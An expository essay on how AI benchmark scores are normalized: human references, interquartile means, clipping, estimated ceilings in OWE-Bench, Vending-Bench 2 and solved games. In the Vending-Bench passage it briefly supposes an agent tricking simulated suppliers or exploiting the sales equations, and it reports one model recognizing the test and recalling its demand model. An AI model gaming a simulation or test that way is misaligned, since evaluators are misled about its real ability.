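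The mean is also a poor summary when the world record is the 100% mark. On that scale, Fan gives Agent57 a mean of 126% and GDI-H3 a mean of 154%, although both scored below the record in most games. This is again partly due to James Bond, where GDI-H3 scored nearly 14 times the world record. With each game capped at 200%, even LBC averages only 76.67%, according to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which concludes that no agent has reached 80% of the best human scores on average.

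Fan's agent leads on several of the measures Fan recommends, which is a reason for some caution. But two years earlier, Toromanoff and colleagues had also argued for comparing scores with world records, and their own agent did badly by that standard.

Much of the recent work on Atari measures how quickly an agent learns instead of how well it can eventually play. The Atari 100K benchmark gives agents 400,000 frames of play on each of 26 games. That is a little under two hours, which is close to the tester's practice time, so the tester is a much more sensible reference here than for an agent with decades of practice. On this benchmark, *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025) reports a mean of 162% and a median of 77% for its agent, TWISTER. The agent lost to the tester on at least half of the games, but a reader who saw only the mean would think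 that it usually won.

### How the choice of average changes the ranking

Suppose two agents each play eight games once, and their scores are normalized so that 1 equals the human tester's score. Agent A plays some games very well and others very badly, while agent B does slightly better than the tester on nearly every game.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized scores | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.6, 3, 6, 40 | 0.9, 1, 1.1, 1.3, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.5 |
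| Mean | **6.5** | 1.25 |
| Median | 1.2 | **1.3** |
| Interquartile mean | **1.45** | 1.275 |
| Mean after clipping at 1 | 0.675 | **0.9875** |
| Optimality gap (lower is better) | 0.325 | **0.0125** |

A has the higher mean, with 5 of the 6.5 points coming from its best game, but B has the higher median. With eight games, the median is the average of the fourth and fifth scores. How far the other six scores are above or below those two doesn't affect it, so A could double its scores on its three best games without raising its median.

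*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) recommends the *interquartile mean* as a compromise. It drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. For A this leaves 0.4, 0.8, 1.6 and 3, which average 1.45, so A is ahead again. When an agent trains several times on each game, the calculation pools all the runs before dropping any. The interquartile mean is harder to distort than the mean and uses more of the data than the median. But an agent can fail completely at a quarter of the games without any penalty. If A's two worst scores were far below random play, its interquartile mean would still be 1.45.

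*Clipping* at 1 means counting every score above 1 as 1 before taking the mean. A then gets full credit on only four games and partial credit on some others, and B is far ahead. The *optimality gap* of Agarwal and colleagues is the average amount by which scores fall short of 1, where a score above 1 counts as a shortfall of zero. When no score is below zero, the gap equals 1 minus the clipped mean.

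Agarwal and colleagues also recommend plotting a *performance profile*, which shows the share of runs that score above each threshold. All of B's scores are above 0.5, compared with five of A's eight, but only A has scores above 2, with three. The two curves cross at 1.3, so neither agent is better at every threshold. If no scores are negative, the area under the whole curve is the mean, and the area above the curve between 0 and 1 is the optimality gap.

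All of these rankings are valid. A is the better choice for someone who wants an agent that can excel at a few games, and B is better for someone who needs competent play in every game.

Rank changes like this happen with real agents. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) compares several agents on 56 games with three training runs each. IMPALA-Macro beats plain IMPALA on the mean, 18.01 to 16.55, but loses on the interquartile mean, 2.69 to 3.17. Chance doesn't seem to explain either difference, since the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap.

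The mean is also noisy, because the games with the largest percentages often vary the most between runs. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the agent DreamerV3 averaged 664,529 points on Atlantis, with a 95% confidence interval from 197,588 to 973,362. Normalized with Fan's reference scores, that interval runs from about 1,140% to 5,940%, which is wide enough to move a 57-game mean by 84 percentage points.

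### What clipping hides

Clipping keeps James Bond or Video Pinball from dominating the result, but it also discards everything an agent achieves beyond the human reference. Agent57 is at or above 100% on every game, so its clipped mean is 100%, and no later agent can score higher, even one that broke all 57 world records. Fan points out that Agent57 leads on clipped scores but loses to MuZero, another DeepMind agent, on both the unclipped mean and median. A reader who saw only the clipped scores could conclude that the benchmark had no headroom left, even though most of the records had not been broken.

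"Optimality gap" is a misleading name when a score of 1 is the human reference rather than a proven maximum. An agent with a gap of zero has matched one tester on every game, but it may be far from optimal. In Montezuma's Revenge, a score of 4,753 leaves no gap, though it is only 0.4% of the world record.

Clipping at 0 hides failures, as it does on OWE-Bench. *Co-Design Gym* (Newatia, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2026) compares four methods on 35 tasks that involve designing a robot or other system and training its controller together. Scores are scaled so that random play is 0 and an estimated maximum is 100. One method, FastTD3, scored −1,082 on a grasping task because every hand it designed failed the validity checks and received a fixed penalty. FastTD3 ranks first on the interquartile mean, with 13.5, but last on the plain mean of its 35 published scores, which is about −11. Without the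 grasping task, its plain mean would be about 20. Clipping at 0 would have prevented that swing, but it would also have hidden the failure from readers.

Some papers now report several of these measures together. *From Observations to Events* (2026) gives the mean, median, interquartile mean, optimality gap and performance profiles for its Atari agents. This is good practice because it lets readers see whether a ranking depends on the method of averaging. But all of these numbers use the same human reference, so none measures how far the agents are from the best possible play.

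### When "optimal" means another agent's score

Other reinforcement learning benchmarks normalize scores against a nominal ceiling instead of human performance. In Co-Design Gym, a score of 100 is the highest return the task's rules allow, or an estimate from physics where the rules set no limit. On this scale, the best of the four methods scored below 10 on 11 of the 35 tasks, and the median of the best scores was 22.7.

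Newatia and colleagues conclude that there is substantial headroom. They are probably right about many of the tasks, but the low scores have other possible causes. Each method had only about four hours per run, and a limit derived from physics may be higher than any real design could reach. On three of the five tasks that involve managing a small electricity grid, the best method scored about 96, so those maximums must be close to achievable. Readers can't tell from a score near zero whether a task's maximum is achievable.

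The scores also differ from success rates. On one ball-catching task, the best method scored 33.6 but completed only 16.6% of its catches, because a robot earns partial credit for catching the ball and then dropping it.

Elsewhere "optimal" can mean several things within one table. Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, normalize simulated robot tasks between a random score and an "optimal" one, which they take from earlier papers. The values seem to be of three kinds:

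- For four tasks with a simulated dog, the optimal score is 1,000. This is a true maximum, since an episode has 1,000 steps and each pays at most 1 point.
- For a simulated humanoid, the values are round numbers such as 700 for walking and 800 for standing. They appear to be the thresholds at which the benchmark's developers counted a task as solved, so a better controller could exceed them.
- For five older tasks from a collection called OpenAI Gym, the values are irregular, such as 10,574 for a running robot called HalfCheetah. They appear to be the average scores of TD3, a learning algorithm from 2018, after a million steps of training.

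A normalized score of 0.8 therefore means 80% of the way to a perfect score for the dog, but probably only 80% of the way to an older algorithm's result for HalfCheetah. An average of the two doesn't clearly measure distance from the ceiling.

A normalized score can show which of two agents is better, because both are scored against the same reference values. Nauman and colleagues use it mainly this way, and report that their method improves a strong existing agent by around 10%. But the reference values also affect how much each task counts in the comparison. If the "optimal" score for a task is too low, a gain on that task counts too much, just as a weak human reference inflates scores on James Bond.

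D4RL, a widely used collection of recorded behavior for training agents, has a similar problem with the word "expert". On its simulated walking and running tasks, a score of 100 matches an "expert" agent that the developers trained with a standard algorithm. A new agent that scores 110 has beaten that agent, but the best possible score could be far higher.

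## Kinds of ceiling and how far to trust each

A report can give scores of 60% of the maximum on two benchmarks even though one maximum is mathematically proven and the other is an educated guess. If the ceiling is set too high, the reported percentage will be too low, and vice versa. For example, if the floor is 0, the best possible score is 100 and an agent scores 60, the correct figure is 60%. A report that put the ceiling at 120 would give 50%, and one that put it at 80 would give 75%.

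A ceiling that is too low is fairly easy to catch, because someone eventually beats it. If the ceiling is too high, no result will expose the error, and readers will take the whole gap below it for room to improve.

The table ranks ceilings roughly by the strength of the evidence behind them, for tasks where higher scores are better.

| Ceiling | Evidence | Likely error | Effect on the normalized score |
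|---|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum | A proof or a complete calculation | None, for the task as defined | Correct |
| Proved bound | A proof that nothing can do better | Often too high, never too low | Often too low, never too high |
| Planted optimum | The designer built the problem around a known best solution | None for that problem, which may be unlike real ones | Correct, but may not carry over to real problems |
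| Best known result | Someone has reached it | Often too low, never too high | Often too high, never too low |
| Modelled estimate | A calculation that rests on assumptions | Either way | Either way |
| Author's target | Judgment | Either way, and hard to check | Either way |

Perfect play in Yahtzee or a solved game is an exact optimum. A GPU's hardware limit works as a proved bound if the method and precision are fixed.

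A proved ceiling can still be too high to be useful. Yahtzee's maximum score of 1,575 points is a proved upper bound on any player's average, but ideal play averages only about a sixth of that.

A proved bound can be higher than the true optimum and a best known result can be lower, so it makes sense to publish both. If the best known result is 80 and the proved bound is 120, an agent with 60 points has scored between 50% and 75% of the optimum. Software for planning delivery routes and factory schedules often prints both numbers as it runs, and it can stop when they meet. AI benchmarks rarely report both, even though doing so would often take only an extra column.

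### Problems built around a known answer

A researcher can create a problem that is too large to solve exactly but has a known solution by starting from the solution. Two studies that did this found large gaps between the known solutions and the results of tools that engineers had been developing for years.

Chip placement software decides where each component of a chip should go, usually to keep the total wire length short. Nobody can compute the best placement for a large real circuit, so developers mostly compared their programs with each other. In *Optimality and Scalability Study of Existing Placement Algorithms* (2003), Chang, Cong and Xie built circuits called PEKO (placement examples with known optimal wirelength). They started with a finished layout and added connections only between components that already sat together in the tightest possible block. No other layout could shorten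 any of these connections, so none could shorten the total. They then gave the placement programs the list of components and connections without the layout.

The researchers tested three academic programs and a leading commercial one on circuits of 10,000 to 2 million components. The programs used 1.46 to 2.38 times as much wire as necessary on average, and 1.66 to 2.53 times as much in the worst cases. Their results got 4–25% worse when the circuit grew tenfold.

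Tan and Cong applied the idea to quantum computers in *Optimality Study of Existing Quantum Computing Layout Synthesis Tools* (2020). On many quantum chips, an operation on two qubits (the chip's units of information) only works if they are neighbors. Layout software assigns the program's qubits to places on the chip and adds steps to bring distant ones together. Tan and Cong built their QUEKO circuits using only operations between neighbors, and included a chain of operations that had to run one after another. The chain's length is the shortest possible running time, and the original arrangement achieves it. They then scrambled the qubit labels to hide that arrangement from the software. Tools from Google, IBM, Cambridge Quantum Computing and academia produced circuits that were on average 1.5 to 12 times longer than necessary on a small chip, and 5 to 45 times longer on a larger one.

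Planted problems can be unlike real ones. Every PEKO connection is as short as it can be, whereas real circuits also have some long ones. A QUEKO circuit needs no extra steps if the tool finds the right arrangement, which is rarely true of a useful quantum program. A tool could search for the hidden arrangement directly, score perfectly on QUEKO and be no better on real programs. The PEKO results therefore don't show that real chips used twice as much wire as they needed. But it would be strange for a tool to waste that much wire on PEKO circuits and be close to optimal on messier ones, and comparing the tools only with each other could never have revealed the problem.

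### OWE-Bench: five kinds of ceiling in one average

OWE-Bench, the November 2026 set of 26 long engineering tasks, has ceilings that vary widely in quality. Cole and colleagues state what a perfect score means on every task and what kind of evidence supports it, which is rare among benchmarks. The last column below is calculated from their results on the 21 tasks for which they list an average across all fourteen models.

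| Basis of the ceiling | Tasks | What 100% means on one of them | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | 6 | A small language model, trained by the agent, solves every hidden chess puzzle | 27% |
| Engineering bound | 6 | A quantum chemistry program gets 95% of the way to an estimated 20.5-fold speedup | 21% |
| Best known result plus a margin | 4 | Concrete buildings cost 0.37% less than the best known designs | 30% |
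| Model or reference solution | 8 | A graphics library needs 6.64 times fewer instructions, according to a cost model | 25% |
| Author's target | 2 | An aircraft earns the maximum points, which the author calibrated by hand | 27% |

The averages for each kind of ceiling are close, so no kind looks much stricter than the others. Averages for single tasks differ far more, ranging from 6% to 34% among the engineering bounds alone.

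For this task, 100% is better thought of as a proved upper bound than as an exact ceiling. No agent can do better than getting every puzzle right, but the agent has to do this by training a model with 8 billion parameters on a limited budget, and nobody has shown that such a model can get them all right.

Adding a margin to the best known result makes sense because best known results tend to be lower than the true ceiling, but the size of the margin is a guess. On a task about arranging a program's functions in memory, the best known method closes 35% of the gap to ideal packing and the ceiling is set at 40%, so that method would score about 88%. On a task about compressing database changes, the ceiling is set at a script 6% shorter than the shortest known one.

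The modelled ceilings can be off by a lot. For the graphics library, the cost model gave a range of 3.7 to 8.3 times fewer instructions, and the benchmark uses 6.64. On a logarithmic scale, an agent that cuts the instructions to a third has come 58% of the way to the ceiling used, but it would have come 84% of the way to the low end of the range and 52% of the way to the high end. On another task, the ceiling for a data storage system requires cutting delay to 0.30 times the original, memory to 0.45 times and disk writes to 0.55 times, all at once. Each may be possible by itself, but engineers usually have to trade one against another, so this ceiling could easily be too high.

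The target for an author-set task may also be lower than the best result the task allows. In one of the two tasks, agents train a small model to guess a larger model's next few words, which saves time. The ceiling is the performance reported for an existing method called EAGLE-3, although the task's format allows better performance.

#### What the 54.6% covers

Claude Fable 5.2's leading score of 54.6% is an average over all these scales, and they aren't even the same shape. On five of the six tasks with engineering bounds, the reward is

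reward = ln(1 / (1 − *p*)) / ln 20

where *p* is the share of the distance from baseline to bound. Each halving of the remaining distance adds 0.23, and the reward reaches 1 when the agent has closed 95% of it. An agent that closes half of the distance gets only 23%, and one that scores 50% has closed about 78%. This is a reasonable way to reward the last, hardest improvements. But it means the headline score can't literally be the average share of the gap that the model closed, even though the leaderboard formula looks that simple.

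The published 95% interval for Fable 5.2's score, 46.2% to 63.0%, reflects variation between tasks but not possible errors in the ceilings. Fourteen tasks have ceilings from engineering bounds, models or reference solutions. For a rough estimate of the effect of such errors, suppose that the true maximum on all fourteen is 20% closer to the baseline than the benchmark assumes, that Fable 5.2 averages 54.6% on them, as it does overall, and that scores are proportional to the distance covered from the baseline. Its score on those tasks would then rise to 68%, and its overall score to about 62%. The other models' scores would rise too, so the ranking would probably stay the same, but the claim that the best model is only about halfway to the ceiling is less certain.

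The way Cole and colleagues chose their tasks also lowers the scores. They rejected a task in its current form if a frontier agent, averaged over three attempts, got two thirds of the way from baseline to ceiling. Roughly 400 tasks passed the automated checks, and 26 were included in the benchmark. Cole and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores partly result from this selection and describe these tasks rather than engineering in general.

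The paper doesn't discuss how its test for difficulty can favor tasks with inflated ceilings. The test uses the ceiling, so a task whose ceiling is too high looks harder than it is and is more likely to pass than one whose ceiling is too low. Even if experts' estimates were right on average across all the proposed tasks, those that passed would tend to have ceilings that are too high. It's hard to say how large this effect is, but it applies to any benchmark that filters its tasks by normalized score.

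Clipping scores at the ceiling makes it hard to see when the ceiling is too low. In the memory layout task, all of GPT-6.1 Sol's programs reached the maximum score on the practice cases provided to the agent, so nobody could tell from those scores which program was best. If benchmark developers also publish the unclipped values, readers can spot ceilings that are too low.

### Theoretical and attainable ceilings

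The *theoretical ceiling* is the best value that anything could achieve. Even when this ceiling is correct, an agent may lack the information, time or tools to reach it. The *attainable ceiling* is the best value that an agent could achieve under the test's conditions. Most reports give only one of these ceilings and don't specify which.

Some ceilings in OWE-Bench's scientific tasks depend on information the agent doesn't have, so the agent may be unable to reach them. One task asks agents to fill in the parts of satellite images that clouds have covered, and its ceiling is the performance of a model trained on the hidden answers. The fourteen models tested average 24% on this task, and the best of each model's eight attempts averages 34%. For a storm surge task, the ceiling comes from a forecaster that knows the true physics of the water. By contrast, the reference solution for locating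 a series of earthquakes is a program that works from the public measurements, which the agent also has. An agent could match that ceiling by writing the same program, so if it scores 50%, the shortfall is due to the agent. On the satellite images, part of the shortfall may be impossible to remove. Some outcomes are also partly random, which limits even a forecaster with all the information.

Time limits also lower scores relative to the ceiling. The ceilings are estimates of what current technology allows, but an agent gets only 4 to 18 hours. Across five of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 10 points higher with the full time limit than with half of it, but still finished 50 points below the ceiling.

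*AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) takes its ceiling from much longer training runs than its agents are allowed. The agents adjust the training settings of 30 machine learning projects in five rounds. A score of 0 matches the result from the starting settings, and 1 matches the result reported by the project's developers. The developers used the full training budget, but each run in the main test gets only about 10% of it. The best agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 0.407. Scores rose when the researchers allowed full training, so part of the apparent gap came from the smaller budget rather than poor settings. The published result is also only the best known, so a good agent might beat it, but the benchmark counts any score above 1 as 1.

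They also report each final result as a plain percentage of the published one, which makes the results look much better. Random search, a method that tries settings blindly, averages 63% by this measure, compared with about 80% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the normalized scale, random search scores −0.034, which means it ended up slightly worse than the starting settings. The 63% mostly reflects how good the starting settings already were.

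Sometimes the scoring formula puts the top mark out of reach. In *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026) test agents on problems where each trial takes a lot of resources and the agent can only learn how good a solution is by trying it. The score gives 70% weight to the quality of the best solution so far, averaged over all trials, and 30% to the quality of the best solution at the end. If the maximum quality is 1, an agent can score 1 only by finding a perfect solution on its first new trial. An agent whose quality climbs steadily from 0 to 1 gets about 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3, or 0.65, despite ending with a perfect solution. So the agents' average of 0.661 on one family of mathematical problems doesn't mean they missed a third of the possible quality. The formula is a good way to reward fast progress, but the distance to 1 is a poor measure of how good the final solutions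 were.

Cole and colleagues set their ceilings below a chip's theoretical peak. The quantum chemistry ceiling assumes that a good program can use 35% of the chip's peak arithmetic rate, and a seismic simulation ceiling assumes 56% of the hardware limit. These allowances make each ceiling an estimate of what is attainable, but the estimate depends on judgment as well as the chip's data sheet. If a very good programmer could use 50% of the chip's peak on the chemistry task, the bound would rise from a 20.5-fold speedup to about 29-fold.

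Repeated attempts offer a partial check, because anything an agent has done once is attainable. Fable 5.2 averages 54.6% on OWE-Bench, but its best of eight attempts on each task averages 68.3%. So at least 13.7 of the 45.4 points between its average and the ceiling are attainable by the same model under the same conditions. One of its aircraft designs reached the author's target, the only success in 112 attempts by all the models. Nobody knows how much of the remaining 31.7 points is attainable.

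The theoretical ceiling stays the same when agents get more time or better tools, so it is better for tracking progress over years. A developer needs the attainable ceiling to decide whether a low score is caused by the model. On Andon Labs' page for the floor plan test Blueprint-Bench 2, a perfect plan scores 1, but the human reference is 0.586. Gemini 4 Carbon has matched that reference, which leaves 41% of the scale above it. Perhaps the photographs don't show enough to draw a perfect plan, or perhaps people aren't very good at this task. Testing a careful expert with unlimited time could help show which explanation is right.

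### Vending-Bench 2: how much an estimate can move

Vending-Bench 2, also from Andon Labs, gives an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine, and scores the agent on its bank balance after a year. The agent finds suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and pays a $2 daily fee. An agent that did nothing would run out of money in 250 days, so the floor is about zero, and dividing the balance by the ceiling gives a normalized score.

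Andon Labs designed the benchmark without a firm ceiling, and describes a perfect strategy as finding extremely valuable goods, getting suppliers to give them away, and keeping the machine in the best possible configuration. The suppliers are language models, so an agent could trick them into giving away stock, and it could also exploit the equations that generate sales. These tactics would earn a great deal of money, but they would test the agent's skill at manipulating a simulation rather than running a shop.

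Andon Labs therefore estimates what a good strategy would earn, using three assumptions:

- The player sells the most profitable kind of product that models had found in early runs.
- The player negotiates suppliers down to half price.
- The player uses the first 60 days of sales to work out the best way to stock the machine.

This comes to about $206 a day for 302 days, or roughly $63,000. Andon Labs considers the first two assumptions conservative, partly because its real vending machines have sold much more expensive things, such as tungsten cubes. The figure comes from a calculation rather than from a person who ran the business, so Epoch AI goes beyond the evidence when it treats the figure as the level of a skilled human.

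In mid-November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Andon Labs' leaderboard with $16,484, followed by GPT-6 Astra with $15,515, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. The $970 lead is weak evidence that Gemini 4 Carbon is better, since the leaderboard gives Astra's average an uncertainty of $1,074. Andon Labs originally estimated that a good player could earn ten times as much as the best models of the time. That estimate is now 3.8 times Gemini 4 Carbon's score, which means the model has reached 26% of it.

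The next table changes one assumption at a time. The rows about discounts add the assumption that suppliers first ask for 60% of the price customers pay. A 50% discount lowers this to 30%, which leaves a profit of 70% of the customer's price.

| Assumption | Estimated ceiling | Gemini 4 Carbon's share |
|---|---|---|
| As published | $63,000 | 26% |
| The learning period takes 120 days | about $50,000 | 33% |
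| Suppliers give 25% off | about $50,000 | 33% |
| Suppliers give no discount | $36,000 | 46% |
| Suppliers give the goods away | $90,000 | 18% |
| The product earns twice as much per day | $126,000 | 13% |

The same result could therefore be anything from 13% to 46% of a good year, and none of these scenarios is absurd. The estimate is good enough to show that the models have room to improve, but too imprecise to support a statement such as "models have reached a quarter of human ability." The choice of product affects the estimate most and is also the hardest assumption to bound.

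One result supports Andon Labs' emphasis on negotiation. Claude Fable 5.2, which leads OWE-Bench, came twelfth with $9,628. 新智元, citing a post by Andon Labs, reports that it placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and paid 40% more for the same goods. It ranked twelfth even though its output showed that it recognized the test and recalled from the benchmark's paper how the simulation models demand, which an ordinary shopkeeper wouldn't know.

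### When nobody knows the optimum

If no one can defend a ceiling, the simplest option is to use a scale with no maximum, such as money. Andon Labs fits a line through the record scores on Vending-Bench 2 and finds that they have risen by about $822 a month. That rate doesn't depend on the $63,000 estimate, but a forecast of when models will reach the ceiling does. At that pace, it would take nearly five years to get from $16,484 to $63,000, but less than two and a half to reach the $36,000 in the table.

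When results differ by large factors, counting doublings is often better. The 1,264-fold gap between the top and bottom models on E-Commerce Bench is a little over ten doublings. A model that doubles its result moves up one step wherever it starts, and the scale has no upper limit. However, no open-ended scale can show how much room for improvement is left. Readers also can't compare a dollar score with a running time, so a single average over many tasks still requires a reference value for each task.

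Another option is to use the strongest current model as the upper reference. Developers often do this informally. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes the company's Beam model as approaching Qwen 3.8-Max, a stronger model, on a test of long documents. This reference is known to be attainable because a real system has reached it, and it doesn't have to be estimated. But it rises whenever a better model appears. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 on Vending-Bench 2 in September 2026, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). That was 93% of the leading score then, but only 88% of the new leading score by mid-November, although GPT-6 Sol's result hadn't changed. A model can also reach 100% on this scale when every model is bad at the task.

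For open scientific and industrial problems, a best known result with a date attached is about as much as anyone can offer, even if it is labeled "the best attainable result". *Apodex Discovery* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses that label for the top of the scale in TRACES, a benchmark of such problems. The paper's system beat the best published results by 7% on four tasks that involve designing virus shells, which scientists use to deliver gene therapies. The published results were therefore below the true ceiling, and the new ones may be well below it too.

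A fixed reference avoids most of the drift. A benchmark can permanently fix 100% at the best result known on a certain date and let later systems score 110% or 300%. If someone later proves what the optimum is, anyone with the raw scores can recalculate the percentages in a few minutes. Without the raw scores, they would have to run the old models again, and some may no longer be available.

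## Solved games: superhuman play and perfect play

In a solved game, the result of perfect play is known, so evaluators don't have to estimate the ceiling. A raw score can still mislead, though. Tic-tac-toe ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake, so the best possible win rate against a perfect opponent is zero.

Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, had nine language models each play 100 games of tic-tac-toe against a perfect program. Gemini 3.1 Pro drew all 100 games, the best possible result against a perfect opponent, while GPT-5 nano drew 76, lost 22 and failed to produce a legal move in the other two. Reporting only win rates would have hidden this difference, because neither model won a game.

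The best possible win rate depends on the opponent as well as the game. In the version of Nim that Rada and Lisý used, players take stones from four piles and whoever takes the last stone loses. The second player can always force a win from the starting position in their tests. Each model moved second in half its games, so the best possible win rate against a perfect opponent was 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 both reached it. Against a weaker program, Gemini 3.1 Pro won all 100 games and GPT-5.4 won 86, although the program moved second in 50 of its games against each model and could have won all 50 with perfect play.

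Normalizing scores doesn't help if the ceiling is wrong. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) scores a search program by how much of the gap to a game's highest payoff it closes. Suppose a win pays 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and a program raises its average against a perfect tic-tac-toe player from −0.2 to 0. That is the best possible average against a perfect player, but the formula credits the program with closing only 17% of the gap. The paper's system also keeps replacing its opponents with stronger ones, so the highest payoff may get harder to reach over time.

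### Three degrees of solution

A game is *ultra-weakly solved* if someone has proved what result perfect play gives from the starting position, even if nobody knows how to play perfectly. It is *weakly solved* if someone also has a strategy that secures that result from the start, whatever the opponent does. It is *strongly solved* if a program can find a best move in every legal position, including those that arise only after mistakes.

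An ultra-weak solution can prove that a player has a winning move without identifying it, as in the game of Chomp. Two players take turns choosing a square from a rectangular grid and removing it, along with every remaining square that is neither higher nor further left. The player who has to take the top-left square loses. On any board with more than one square, the first player can force a win. If taking only the bottom-right square wins, the first player can do that. If it doesn't, the second player has a winning reply. That reply would have removed the bottom-right square anyway, so the first player could have opened with it and won.

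| Game | Degree of solution | Result of perfect play |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | Strong | Draw |
| Connect Four | Strong | First player wins |
| Checkers | Weak | Draw |
| Chess | Strong for endgames with up to seven pieces, otherwise unsolved | Unknown |
| Heads-up limit hold'em (two-player poker with fixed bet sizes) | Weak, apart from a tiny remaining error | The dealer has an advantage |

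Programs usually solve endgames by working backwards from finished games, a method that *Learning to Play* (2026) calls retrograde analysis. A position is won if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and lost if every move leaves the opponent in a won one. Any other position is a draw. Chinook, the champion checkers program, got much of its strength from a database built this way, which covered every position with up to eight pieces.

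Two people independently solved Connect Four in 1988. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware* (Böck, 2025) describes an 89.6 GB table of the correct result for every position, produced in 47 hours on one processor core. If both sides play perfectly, the first player opens in the center column and wins with the 41st disc.

### Grading every move

A solver can also grade individual moves. Rada and Lisý count a move as optimal if a perfect player could have chosen it, and report the share of a model's moves that are optimal. They leave out positions in which every legal move is optimal, since even a random player would get those right.

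Positions where no move can be a mistake are common. All nine opening moves in tic-tac-toe lead to a draw under perfect play, so the first move can't be wrong. If the board fills up, the first player's fifth and last move is forced. If that player makes one mistake in the three moves between, and the opponent fails to punish it, the score is 80% counting all five moves but 67% counting only the three that could have been wrong. Lost positions also inflate the score. When every move loses, every move counts as optimal, so a player who blundered early would get full credit for the rest of the game.

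On this measure, GPT-5 nano scored 88% at tic-tac-toe and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 100%. GPT-5 nano drew only 76% of its games because a single mistake is enough to lose to a perfect opponent.

Solvers differ in how strict they are. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2026) uses a Connect Four solver that counts the moves left in the game, so it ranks a quick win above a slow one. The paper's solver for the board game Hex determines only who wins. The paper also measures *regret*, the average value an agent gives up by not choosing the best move, so throwing away a win counts as worse than throwing away a draw.

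### AlphaZero-style agents in Connect Four and Chomp

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that it lost none of its 100 games against the leading chess program Stockfish. This is strong evidence that AlphaZero was better than Stockfish under the match conditions, but a match can't reveal mistakes that neither player noticed.

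Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, looked for such mistakes by training agents of the same kind on games with exact solvers. Each agent has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search that looks ahead from those suggestions. The agents trained by playing against themselves, in about 14,000 games of Connect Four or 7,000 of Chomp. A second version also learned from the solver's best moves. Kong, Ram and Yu trained each version three times, had it play 60 games against itself, and checked every move. They also tested it on a few dozen positions reached by random play.

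| Game and agent | Games without a mistake | Moves matching the solver | Matches in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four, standard | 0 of 60 | 79% | 59% |
| Connect Four, solver-taught | 0 of 60 | 85% | 77% |
| Chomp 9×10, standard | 0 of 60 | 61% | 50% |
| Chomp 9×10, solver-taught | 34 of 60 | 95% | 100% |
| Chomp 10×11, standard | 0 of 60 | 47% | 40% |
| Chomp 10×11, solver-taught | 60 of 60 | 100% | 83% |

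On average, the standard Connect Four agent left the winning path on about the second move of the game. Learning from the solver delayed this first mistake only to about the sixth move.

Kong and colleagues publish one of the standard agent's games move by move. The first player opened in the second column from the right, which turned a forced win into a forced loss. The second player's mistake on the 10th move made the position a draw, and the first player's mistake on the 11th made it a loss for the first player again. The second player gave up the win again on the 14th move, then made a losing mistake on the 22nd. The first player won with the 39th disc. Five moves had changed the result that perfect play would lead to, but the winner was the same as in a perfect game, so someone who saw only the result would have had no reason to suspect a mistake.

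The solver marked three other moves in that game as mistakes because they made a win slower or a loss faster. This makes the study's standard stricter than keeping a won game won. But the standard is too lenient in another way, because it counts positions where every legal move is optimal, which were ten of the game's 39. Leaving them out lowers the agent's match with the solver from 79% to 72%. The study also doesn't report what a random player would score, so it's hard to say how much skill 79% represents.

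In Chomp, the standard agent played published games perfectly on two square boards, where the first player can win with a simple rule. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned corner, which leaves one row and one column of equal length, and then copies each of the opponent's moves in the row onto the column, and vice versa. On the two rectangular boards, which have no such rule, the standard agent got the first move wrong in all 60 games. In the published 10×11 game, the first three moves were all mistakes, and the second player then found a winning move every time and won. Giving the network the last few positions as well as the current one didn't help.

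On the 10×11 board, the solver-taught agent made no mistakes in 60 games from the starting position but chose wrongly in 6 of 35 random positions. This gap resembles the difference between weak and strong solutions. The 60 games don't amount to a weak solution, though, because the agent played against itself and faced only its own moves.

Kong and colleagues suspect that self-play produces misleading training data. In 14% of the Connect Four positions that were theoretically lost for the player to move, that player won because the opponent made a mistake. The network then learns to rate these positions as good. This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't isolate it as the cause.

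The paper's central claim is that superhuman play isn't perfect play. It shows that its agents were far from perfect, but it reports no matches against people or other programs, so it doesn't show that they were superhuman. The agents also had little training, and longer training might have removed some of their mistakes.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero, is better evidence for the claim because it is far stronger than any person. *Chess AI* (2021) describes a difficult puzzle in which Leela missed a forced checkmate after searching 60 million positions, 92.5% of which followed a single first move. *Impartial Games* (2022) gives an easier case, in which Leela's network initially ranked another move above the one that starts a checkmate in two. The search corrected this in under a millisecond. These are single positions, so they don't show how often Leela makes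 mistakes.

### Why beating every opponent isn't enough

In poker and other games with hidden information, the best move often depends on how predictable a player is. If a player bets only with good cards, opponents will fold whenever that player bets. Perfect play therefore means choosing actions with the right probabilities, and the usual standard is an *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent.

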